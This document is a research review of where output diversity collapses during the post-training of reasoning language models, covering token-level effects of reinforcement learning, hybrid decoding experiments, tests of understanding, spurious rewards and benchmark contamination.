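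## At which stage of training, and at which words, the narrowing occurs

Many reasoning models go through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and they can lose much of their variety during the fine-tuning. Most proposed remedies, however, change reinforcement learning, on the assumption that it causes the narrowing.

### Losses before reinforcement learning

In *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) reported that pass@k fell quickly during supervised fine-tuning even while pass@1 rose, and that later reinforcement learning did not restore it. In a fuller paper, *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), the team fine-tuned models with 0.5 and 2 billion parameters for ten passes over worked solutions to maths problems. Pass@1 kept rising long after pass@4 and pass@32 had peaked. As fine-tuning went on, 100 traces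 on the same grade-school problem contained fewer different answers and fewer different sequences of arithmetic operations, so the loss of diversity was not only in wording.

When the team applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints of the smaller model, pass@1 improved further, but pass@k at larger k could keep falling. Their analysis of a simplified case shows that reinforcement learning, with or without a KL penalty, doesn't rebalance strategies that fine-tuning has made rare. This is consistent with the analyses of the training objective in the previous section.

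The effect was weaker in a model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 114,000 questions with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Its output became less varied, but pass@16 and pass@32 still rose, though more slowly.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) disputes that reinforcement learning causes a collapse. In its comparisons of models before and after training, pass@5 and pass@10 mostly rose along with pass@1. Pass@k could still fall at larger k, because the curves Yue and colleagues measured crossed only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

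### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared the stages directly. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. The versions they tested have 7 billion parameters and come from the same base model by three routes:

- The Think models learned from 2.3 million reasoning traces by two stronger models. They then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally RLVR.
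- The Instruct models went through the same stages, but their fine-tuning examples had no reasoning traces and came from more sources.
- The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, from maths to story writing, and measured the average distance between the outputs' embeddings. The table shows how much each training stage changed this distance, as a percentage of the base model's value.

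| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

On the two longer routes, reinforcement learning caused very little of the loss. The breadth of the fine-tuning data seems to matter a great deal. Fine-tuning for the Instruct route started from the Think model that had already lost 62%, and its more varied examples typically recovered about 40% of that loss.

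The averages obscure a large effect in maths, however. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, reinforcement learning on the Instruct route removed 37% of the base model's variety. The RL-Zero result is also less reassuring than it looks, because training that hardly changes a model's accuracy may hardly change its variety either. The RL-Zero models answered 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model.

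Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers in maths, 57% to 64% of the drop in variety remained. They removed the Think models' reasoning traces before measuring, so two different derivations with the same final write-up counted as identical.

### Variety in the traces themselves

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li measured the entropy of the first calculation that a model writes in a trace, and how often whole sequences of calculations differed between attempts. The table gives averages over six maths benchmarks for two families of 7-billion-parameter models.

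| Model | Accuracy, one attempt | Entropy of first calculation | Distinct sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, base model | 37.9% | 1.06 | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, after reinforcement learning | 51.0% | 0.74 | 44% |
| Olmo 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 44.7% | 1.19 | 77% |
| Olmo 3, after DPO | 50.8% | 1.27 | 79% |
| Olmo 3, after reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 1.14 | 76% |

Reinforcement learning nearly halved the share of distinct sequences when it started from the Qwen base model, but barely changed it in Olmo 3. The two families differ in data and training recipes, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier stages, but it does show that a large gain in accuracy can come without much narrowing. Long traces rarely match exactly, which inflates the last column for models that write more.

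Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model either. Zhou and Li trained a 3-billion-parameter model on solved Countdown problems. When each training problem came with one solution, the model found 47% of the valid solutions to new problems. With eight solutions per problem, it found 77%.

Timing also matters within a reinforcement learning run. In another Countdown experiment, they trained a base model of the same size with PPO and counted how many of the valid solutions it found in 320 attempts.

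| PPO step | Accuracy, one attempt | Problems solved in 256 attempts | Valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

The first 50 steps widened the model's range, largely because the base model seldom wrote an answer in a valid format, but the later steps narrowed it. A study that compared only the first and last rows would report a small gain and miss most of the later loss.

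Together, these results indicate that other training stages cause part of the narrowing, so comparing a base model with a finished model that went through every stage can't show what reinforcement learning contributed. But reinforcement learning can also narrow a model on its own, as it did in the Qwen model above and in the maths models that Yue and colleagues tested, which had no supervised stage.

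### How few tokens change

The changes that reinforcement learning makes are concentrated in a small share of tokens. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, took responses written by trained models and compared the trained and base models' probabilities for the next token at every position. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q) / 2

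Here p and q are the two models' probabilities. The divergence is 0 when they agree completely and 0.69 when no token has a nonzero probability in both. If one model splits its probability 80/20 between two tokens and the other splits it 20/80, the divergence is 0.19.

They studied two trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B. In one, called SimpleRL, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions. In the other, trained with DAPO, it was close to zero at more than 83%. DAPO allows larger changes because it uses looser clipping and no KL penalty. In both, the average divergence was highest near the start of a response and rose a little again near the end.

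To test whether these few positions matter, Meng and colleagues had one model write a response but took the next token from the other model wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. The table shows the results on AIME 2024. It counts only swaps that changed the token.

| Main writer | Tokens taken from | Swaps per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8% → over 25% |
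| SimpleRL | Base model | 29 | 5.0% | 26% → under 8.3% |
| Base model | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8% → over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model | 173 | 10.1% | 45% → under 8.5% |

Substituting a few dozen tokens was enough to give the base model SimpleRL's accuracy, or to make SimpleRL lose it. Most of the base-model tokens substituted into SimpleRL's outputs looked reasonable in context, but the reasoning after them went wrong more often.

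At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the trained model's top-ranked token was already among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Under DAPO, only about 5% of the top-ranked tokens at these positions had a base-model probability below 0.01. Supervised fine-tuning on traces from DeepSeek-R1 changed many more positions and more often promoted tokens from outside the base model's top three.

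### Borrowing the trained model's choices

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a closely related experiment in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* and also measured how training changed the variety of responses. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without supervised fine-tuning, and tested it on the 120 problems from AIME 2022 to 2025. Each model made 16 attempts per problem, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. It also made the responses start much more alike. Judged by their first 300 characters, the base model's 16 responses to a problem had an average of 15.6 different openings, and the trained model's had 3.2.

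Their hybrid, RL-Replace, writes one token at a time:

1. Both models read the text so far, and each names its most likely next token.
2. If the two tokens differ, the hybrid writes the trained model's token.
3. If they agree, the hybrid samples the next token from the base model as usual.

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the hybrid's tokens, or roughly 250 per response. The hybrid reached 18.4% accuracy, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval, 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, it recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including one from the Llama family.

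A token taken from the trained model can affect everything after it, because the base model continues from the new text. The hybrid's responses averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and almost twice the base model's 3,248.

### The first word and the later ones

All 1,920 hybrid responses began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. To test the effect of this word, Zhang and colleagues had the base model start with it and write the rest alone. They also tried having the base model use its own most likely token wherever the two models disagreed, and using a rule to insert "Wait" at fixed kinds of places.

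| Method | One attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model with "Wait" inserted by rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Base model starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, with its own top token at disagreements | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Hybrid | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Starting with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. This figure is uncertain, since the base model's accuracy varied by about two points between runs and the whole effect is three points. The recovery may also have little to do with reasoning. In 43% of the hybrid's responses, "Alright" replaced "Assistant", which suggests that the base model was about to continue the chat format instead of starting on the problem.

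The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 points. Few of them looked like signs of reflection. In 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three quarters of the changes were ordinary differences in wording, and less than 3% were words such as "Alright" and "Wait".

But some of those rare words mattered a great deal. One AIME problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers satisfy an equation. The hybrid found 51 pairs of one kind and 67 of another, for a total of 118. The base model's most likely next token would have started a new section, but the trained model's token was "Wait". The base model then did most of the checking for overlap, found one pair it had counted twice, and gave the correct answer, 117.

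The rule for inserting "Wait" more than halved accuracy, so the benefit depends on where the word appears. The base model's uncertainty predicts well where the two models' probabilities differ most, but the methods that used only the base model could not supply the right token at those positions.

### A test of power sampling

Power sampling, which favours responses that the base model already considers likely, did not reproduce the gain on AIME. Zhang and colleagues tested it with the settings of Karan and Du, who proposed the method. On AIME 2024, power sampling scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling. On AIME 2025, it scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling, but this was close to the 13.3% from always taking the most likely next token. A larger model with 8 billion parameters did slightly worse with power sampling than with ordinary sampling on both exams.

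On the easier MATH-500, power sampling helped all three base models but recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from training. It didn't extend coverage there either. Given eight attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 400 of the 500 problems with power sampling and 408 without it.

These results are evidence against the idea that RLVR only sharpens the base model's distribution over whole responses. However, the length limit may have contributed to the gap. On AIME, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% with ordinary sampling to 22% with power sampling, and more responses ended in repetition. A longer limit or a better sampler might narrow the gap.

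### Accuracy without the full loss of variety

The hybrid produced 9.7 different openings in 16 responses, compared with 3.2 for the trained model and 15.6 for the base model. The table shows the percentage of the 120 AIME problems that each model solved as the number of attempts grew.

| Model | 1 attempt | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
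| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 61.0 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 58.1 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, hybrid | 27.2 | 51.7 | 58.3 | 64.2 | 72.5 |

The base model caught up with the trained one by 256 attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' work, while the hybrid scored about six points higher than either. Its lead over the smaller trained model is statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 11.0 points. Its lead over the base model is less certain, because that interval, from −0.3 to 10.7, includes zero.

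The benefit came from combining the two models within a single response. When the researchers instead generated 92% of responses with the trained model and the rest with the base model, accuracy matched the hybrid's, but 256 attempts solved only 61.5% of the problems. Changing the trained model's temperature didn't help either.

The comparison has limits. The hybrid runs both models for every token, so equal numbers of attempts don't mean equal compute. The 8,192-token limit may lower the trained model's scores, because its responses are already long. Detailed tests of the opening and of inserted words used only the 4-billion-parameter pair. The scores also count only final answers, so an answer that is right by luck counts as correct. The hybrid had more chances of this in 256 attempts because it gave more different answers per problem than the trained model did (8.8 compared with 8.0).

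### The first step of a solution

A different opening may be only a different phrase, or it may start a different solution. Countdown makes it possible to tell these apart, because a program can list every solution. Zhou and Li grouped solutions by their first number and first operation. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, for example, 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 belong to the same group because both begin with "4 ×". The chance of solving a problem through a given group is then:

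P(solve through the group) = P(start in the group) × P(finish, having started there)

They first used early and late checkpoints from the same training run to score correct solutions written by a program. In the PPO run, the average log-probability of tokens up to the first operation fell by 4.50, and that of later tokens fell by 0.28. This means a typical early token became about 90 times less likely, and a typical later one about 1.3 times less likely. In a separate GRPO run, the drops were 8.08 and 0.71. Some of the early drop could reflect unfamiliar phrasing in the program's text, but in the PPO run the largest drop was on the first number, which helps determine the group.

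They then gave the late PPO model the start of a solution, such as "Let me try: 4 ×", and let it finish. The share of attempts that reached a correct solution in the chosen group rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. With the same kind of help, the checkpoint from step 50 reached only 11.3%, so the model had become better at finishing these solutions, even though it rarely started them on its own.

The most extreme cases are 28 groups that the model used at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. When given the first number and operation, the step-275 model finished 52.9% of attempts correctly, about the same as the step-50 model's 47.5%. Someone who only counted solutions in free sampling would have concluded that the model had lost these methods.

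After the first operation, a Countdown solution needs only 6 to 10 more tokens of calculation, so there is little left to get wrong. Ordinary maths is a harder test. Zhou and Li gave trained models first calculations that only the base model had used. The trained models then answered correctly 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH500. On one GSM8K problem, the base model had worked backwards from the final total in 10 of 59 correct attempts, and the trained model did so in none of 64. A correct answer after a supplied first step doesn't prove that the trained model kept to the base model's method, since it could have returned to its usual one.

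Asking the trained Countdown model for a different method hardly helped, but blending its later layers with those from step 50 raised the share of valid solutions found in 64 attempts from 11.1% to 15.2%, with no loss of accuracy. Dang and colleagues averaged the parameters of an early and a late checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning, which improved both pass@1 and pass@k. Reinforcement learning starting from the averaged model then reached higher accuracy with less data.

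### What this means for the sharpening view

The token results partly support the sharpening view. RLVR leaves most of the base model's predictions alone, and where it changes them, it usually promotes a token that was already a strong candidate. The base model can also write most of a successful response itself if it is given the right tokens at a few points.

But a whole response can be very unlikely even if every token in it is a plausible choice, as in the earlier example of a six-step solution. The small number of changed tokens therefore doesn't show that the base model would have written the same solutions within a practical number of attempts. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their hybrid doesn't prove that training created reasoning the base model lacked.

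The hybrid nearly matched the trained model's accuracy on a single attempt, while keeping more variety and solving more problems in 256 attempts, so much of the gain in accuracy doesn't depend on the full loss of variety. The gain and the narrowing may also come partly from different parts of a response. In Countdown, the narrowing was greatest before the first operation, while on AIME more of the gain in accuracy came from tokens after the opening. Neither study tested whether a model could combine the base model's range of openings with the trained model's later choices.

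## Whether a model that reasons in fewer ways understands less

A model that always solves a problem the same way may have lost the ability to use other methods, or it may have settled on the best one. Whether it understands less depends partly on what "understanding" means, and researchers use the word in at least three ways.

### Three meanings of understanding

The simplest way to judge a model's understanding is by whether its answers are right. Few people defend this standard as a theory, but Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that people routinely treat a high benchmark score as evidence that a model has grasped a subject. By this standard, a model that comes to reason in fewer ways but answers more accurately understands more. CoT-Pass@K is a stricter version because it also requires a sound reasoning trace.

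For Mancoridis and colleagues, understanding a concept requires using it consistently. Someone who understands a concept can define it, recognise examples, produce new ones and correct faulty ones. A model that defines a concept perfectly but then misapplies it fails this standard.

Under the third meaning, a model understands a kind of problem if its internal procedure fits the problem's structure. Beckmann and Queloz defend an account of this sort. By this standard, a model that had memorised a table of sums would not understand addition, even if it gave the same answers as a model that carried digits.

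According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Yildirim and Paul credit language models only with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions, and Goddu and colleagues deny that current models have any genuine understanding. If they are right, reinforcement learning can't reduce a model's understanding, because the model has none.

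### Why a few questions can test a person

A teacher can find out whether a pupil understands haiku by asking a few questions, because people misunderstand the concept in only a few ways. A pupil who thinks the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake every time, so one or two questions will reveal it.

Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation as a rule that labels every possible example of a concept as valid or invalid. A keystone set is a smallest set of questions that nobody with a mistaken human interpretation would answer entirely correctly. A person who answers them all correctly must therefore have the correct interpretation. A model, however, could answer them all correctly and still misinterpret the concept in a way that people don't.

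Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions about a concept, which allow 1,024 patterns of answers. If people only produce the correct pattern and two mistaken ones, two well-chosen questions (a "keystone set") are enough to identify those who understand. If a model could produce any pattern, 256 patterns would still be possible after it answered those two questions correctly, and only one of them is entirely correct. Mancoridis and colleagues say a model has "potemkin understanding" when it answers a keystone set correctly without interpreting the concept correctly. The term comes from the fake villages that were only façades.

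### Defining a concept and applying it

To look for such cases, they used definitions as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, they then set three kinds of task:

- Classification: the model decides whether an example fits the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme.
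- Generation: the model writes an example under constraints, such as a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy.
- Editing: the model changes an example so that it starts or stops fitting the concept.

GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB poem the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete such a poem, it used "soft" as a rhyme for "out". When asked separately, it answered that the two words don't rhyme.

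The table shows each model's failure rate in percent. The published classification rates are twice as high, because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled them so that 1 would correspond to guessing.

| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 29 | 43 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 | 38 | 36 |
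| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 |

DeepSeek-R1 is the only reasoning model in the table. Compared with DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model, it was slightly better at classification and clearly worse at editing.

Two automatic tests also covered OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini. In the first, a model wrote an example or a counterexample of a concept and then classified it in a separate query. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 6.5%, DeepSeek-R1 2% and o3-mini 1.5%. In the second, a model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote related questions, answered them and graded the answers. The grades were wrong or inconsistent in 33% of cases for o1-mini and o3-mini and 25% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 19% for DeepSeek-V3. The reasoning models were unusually consistent in the first test but not in the second.

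A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that people also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human comparison group. Both objections are serious because the study's argument depends on what people can do once they can define a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the first objection by simulating stricter keystones, which required several correct classifications as well as a definition. Models that passed these did only modestly better on further questions. The post also objects that doubling the rates makes them hard to read, but its corrected table also halves the generation and editing rates, which had never been doubled.

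The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and no one seems to have repeated the test on newer ones. A related weakness was still present in mid-2026. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro worked with altered laws of physics, and none of 15 trials passed the combined test. Typically, a model named the altered law correctly but then calculated with an ordinary one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the potemkin result and similar findings as signs of real but uneven understanding.

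These results show that a model can explain a concept correctly but fail to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't measure how many methods a model used or how models changed during reinforcement learning, so the results don't show whether the variety of a model's methods matters to its understanding.

### Four solvers and one problem

A problem from the 2023 AMC, an American mathematics competition, helps distinguish variety from understanding. The task is to find the number of digits in 8⁵ · 5¹⁰ · 15⁵. One method is to split the number into prime factors and pair each 2 with a 5, which gives 243 · 10¹⁵, a number with 18 digits. Another is to take the base-10 logarithm, about 17.4, round it down and add 1. *DyJR* reports that a base model used both methods.

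Four solvers might each attempt a problem eight times and answer 18 every time. Two of them understand the problem, and one of these two always solves it by pairing factors. The other two don't understand it. One writes different remarks about powers and digits each time, then gives a memorised answer. The other always counts the 15 fives and adds 3, because that rule has worked before.

| Solver | Original problem | With 8⁴ in place of 8⁵ | Original problem, pairing forbidden |
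|---|---|---|---|
| Varied, understands | 18, by pairing or logarithms | 17 | 18, by logarithms |
| Uniform, understands | 18, by pairing | 17 | 18, by logarithms |
| Varied, does not understand | 18, after changing remarks | 18 (wrong) | 18, without a valid derivation |
| Uniform, does not understand | 18, by counting fives | 18 (wrong) | 18, without a valid derivation |

Accuracy on the original problem doesn't distinguish the four solvers, and sorting them by variety groups them wrongly, because it puts the expert who always uses the best method with the solver who has a bad rule. A solver could realistically understand a problem but use only one method, or vary its reasoning without understanding. Many experts have a favourite method, and template collapse produces models whose reasoning is varied but not specific to the problem.

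Changing a number in the problem exposes both solvers who lack understanding. Forbidding the pairing method exposes both only if someone checks the derivation, because a solver who has memorised the answer can still give it whichever methods are banned.

### The case for a link

The best reason to expect a link is that understanding why a method works often helps a solver find other methods. Pairing factors works because the number of digits depends on the number's size relative to powers of ten, which logarithms also measure. A solver who sees this and knows logarithms can switch to them when pairing is impossible, but one who learned pairing as a recipe cannot. If a model could once solve a problem in both ways and can now use only one, it has probably lost some of its understanding of how the two are related.

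Research on people gives some support to the idea that reasoning in fewer ways goes with understanding less. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) describes experiments in which people kept using a complicated way of measuring water with jugs when a simple one would have worked. It also cites research that links deeper conceptual understanding to the ability to switch methods, and notes that students who have seen several strategies adapt better to unfamiliar problems.

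Something similar may hold for language models. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared two training sets of 7,408 solutions to grade-school maths problems. One had a single solution to each of 7,408 problems, and the other had 16 approaches to each of 463. Training on the second set gave better results at every k, with an average relative improvement of about 7%. In this comparison, training on many methods was more useful than training on many problems.

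But the psychological research is about the ability to switch strategies when there is a reason to. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) describes flexible reasoning as knowing when to use a strategy as well as how. It cites a study in which children aged three to seven gradually learned which riddles needed an inventive answer and which were straightforward. A child who answered every riddle inventively would have given more varied answers but would have been less flexible.

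Counting the methods a model produces doesn't establish what others it could use if it had to. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that four models with strong accuracy produced fewer distinct valid strategies than appeared in a reference set of human solutions, especially in geometry and number theory. The models also found valid strategies missing from the human set, mostly in combinatorics and probability. The human solutions came from an online community, so the comparison is probably between one model and many people.

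### The case against a link

Reinforcement learning could also make a model narrower by removing only its mistakes and lucky guesses. Suppose a base model makes 16 attempts at the digit problem. It pairs factors correctly in eight, uses logarithms correctly in two, and tries four mistaken methods in the other six. After training, it pairs factors in 12 and uses logarithms in four. The number of methods has fallen from six to two, but the four it lost were all mistaken.

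This explanation could account for some of the published evidence, such as the strategy count in *DyJR*, which includes failed attempts, and pass@k on tests that check only the answer. But it can't account for all of it, because Lee and colleagues and d'Aliberti and colleagues found that variety also falls among correct solutions.

Those who doubt that reasoning in fewer ways means understanding less can still reply that a model may remain able to use a method that has disappeared from its samples. Zhou and Li's Countdown model, for example, could still finish solutions it no longer started. By the standard of consistent use, such a model has kept most of its competence, even though the solutions it tends to start have changed.

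Conversely, a method can exist without being usable by a particular model. For example, a model that makes mistakes with logarithms gains little from knowing that a problem can be solved with them. Lee and colleagues also trained a model to try several approaches to each problem. This improved accuracy on hard benchmarks, mostly on problems that have more than one approach. When they used a stronger model to choose the training problems, the benefit depended on whether the trained model could carry out the stronger model's approaches.

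### What should happen when the usual method is forbidden

The two positions lead to different predictions about what happens when a model can't use its most common method. Suppose a model uses pairing in 60% of attempts and logarithms in 40% before reinforcement learning, and each method succeeds half the time. After training, it uses pairing in 98% and logarithms in 2%. The researcher then forbids pairing.

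If training changed only the model's preference, the model should switch to logarithms and succeed at least half the time. It should do so less often, perhaps 10% of the time, if training damaged its understanding of that method. The difference would be hard to see in ordinary sampling, where correct solutions by logarithms would make up 1% of attempts in the first case and 0.2% in the second.

The model might also ignore the ban and keep pairing factors. If so, it has failed to follow the instruction, but it may still be able to use logarithms. An experiment therefore has to report how often the model obeys the ban and how often it succeeds when it obeys.

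Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, reported both for GPT-4 on 199 of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. Their method, denial prompting, identifies a technique in a solution, such as a loop or recursion, then asks for another solution without that technique or any banned earlier. The last column below is the third divided by the second.

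| Techniques forbidden | Obeyed every ban | Obeyed and correct | Correct among those that obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 16.2% | 16% |
| 1 | 75.4% | 8.1% | 11% |
| 2 | 46.0% | 3.6% | 8% |
| 3 | 33.0% | 1.6% | 5% |
| 4 | 26.1% | 0% | 0% |

As the bans accumulated, GPT-4 broke them more often and made more mistakes when it kept to them. Human performance also fell, so some of the decline reflects harder problems, though people did much better than the models until the third ban. Forbidding a loop may also test knowledge of a programming language more than the ability to find a new idea. GPT-4 predates the current reasoning models, so these results provide no evidence about RLVR.

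*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests the question more directly by altering well-known problems so that the familiar solution no longer works. The test has 84 maths problems and 80 puzzles. In one problem, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and produced the usual Fibonacci sequence. To separate rigidity from misreading, Jang and colleagues measured accuracy only on attempts where a judge model found that the early reasoning had recognised the altered condition.

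| Model | Altered AIME problems, without → with reasoning | Altered puzzles, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 45% → 33% | 74% → 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% → 24% | 74% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 55% → 49% | 66% → 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% → 50% | 70% → 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% → 57% | 80% → 66% |

The reasoning versions did worse in all of these comparisons, though some gaps are well within the margin of error. This is weaker evidence of a link between narrowness and poor understanding than it first appears, because every row except the DeepSeek pair compares a single model with its extended reasoning switched off and on. Qwen3-32B has the same parameters in both modes, so it can't have lost the knowledge it needs for puzzles that it solves with reasoning switched off, but it goes back to a familiar solution when it reasons at length.

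Two further tests support this reading. When Jang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens, its accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 30% to 51%, while its accuracy on the original problems fell from 73% to 29%. Telling the model that the problem contained no typos raised its accuracy on the altered problems to as much as 43%. Some of the failures may occur because the model treats the change as a user's mistake, which is often reasonable when a famous problem appears with one word changed.

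Long reasoning doesn't always make a model more rigid. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that models were less overconfident with long reasoning than with short reasoning on tasks with several solutions, and attributed this to a wider search. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't isolate which part of reinforcement learning, if any, causes the rigidity.

Forbidding shortcuts can also test whether reinforcement learning mainly removes guesses. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) includes a prompt that forbids searching numerically for an answer, extending a pattern without proof, or guessing a value and checking it. A model that can't derive the answer must report that. Under this prompt, the base model should lose more of its correct answers than the trained one if reinforcement learning mostly removes lucky guesses, and the trained model should lose more if it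 mostly teaches more reliable shortcuts.

It seems that no one has tested the same model before and after RLVR while forbidding its usual method. Such a test would work best on a model that already follows instructions, because a raw base model may ignore the ban for reasons unrelated to its reasoning. It would also need a control that forbids a method the model never uses, to measure how much the extra instruction itself lowers performance. Zhou and Li's Countdown experiments are the nearest substitute, and they suggest that the model had kept an ability it no longer used when asked to.

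## Testing understanding with unfamiliar problems

A model that understands why a solution works should be able to apply it to an unfamiliar problem. This is hard to test, because large models are trained on so much text that few published problems are certain to be new to them. Test designers need to know something about what the model has seen and state clearly how the test problems differ from it. Otherwise a high score may only reflect recall, and a low one is hard to interpret.

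### Higher scores from random rewards

Many studies of RLVR train models from the Qwen2.5 family and test them on MATH-500, whose problems have been public since 2021. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed that a gain on this test can mean little. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, varying only the reward rule between runs. The model's accuracy was 49.4% before training.

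| An attempt earns the reward if | Change on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | +29.1 |
| it gives the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| it gives a particular wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | +24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | +21.4 |
| it puts some answer in the required box | +13.8 |

The coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. With Llama and OLMo models, the last three rules mostly had no effect or lowered accuracy. The effect also shrank on AIME 2025, which was written after the training cutoff of every model in the study. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, while the other rules changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

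It is not obvious why rewarding attempts by coin toss should help, because GRPO compares the attempts in a group with each other. A correct attempt is as likely to be penalised as rewarded, so the effects cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues suspect that the improvement comes from clipping, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability. The usual limit is 20%, so a token that starts at probability 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. Above the upper limit, further rewards have no effect but penalties still pull the probability back down. Below the lower limit, further penalties have no effect but rewards still pull it back up. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which is impossible to reach. Clipping can therefore cause its probability to be pulled back up but never back down, which favours whatever the model already does most.

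Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its reasoning, although it cannot run the code and has to make up the output. It did this in 65% of its answers before training, and those answers were roughly twice as accurate as the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share to as much as 95.6%. Making the model start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training, but the same sentence lowered the accuracy of a Llama model by more than 20 points.

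Code explains only part of the gains. When the researchers withheld the reward from any attempt that contained Python, the gain from the box rule disappeared, but the gain on MATH-500 from rewarding wrong answers did not. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* emphasizes clipping more and recommends a run with random rewards as a routine control.

### Problems the model already knew

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, propose a simpler explanation, that Qwen2.5 had been trained on the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer for 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

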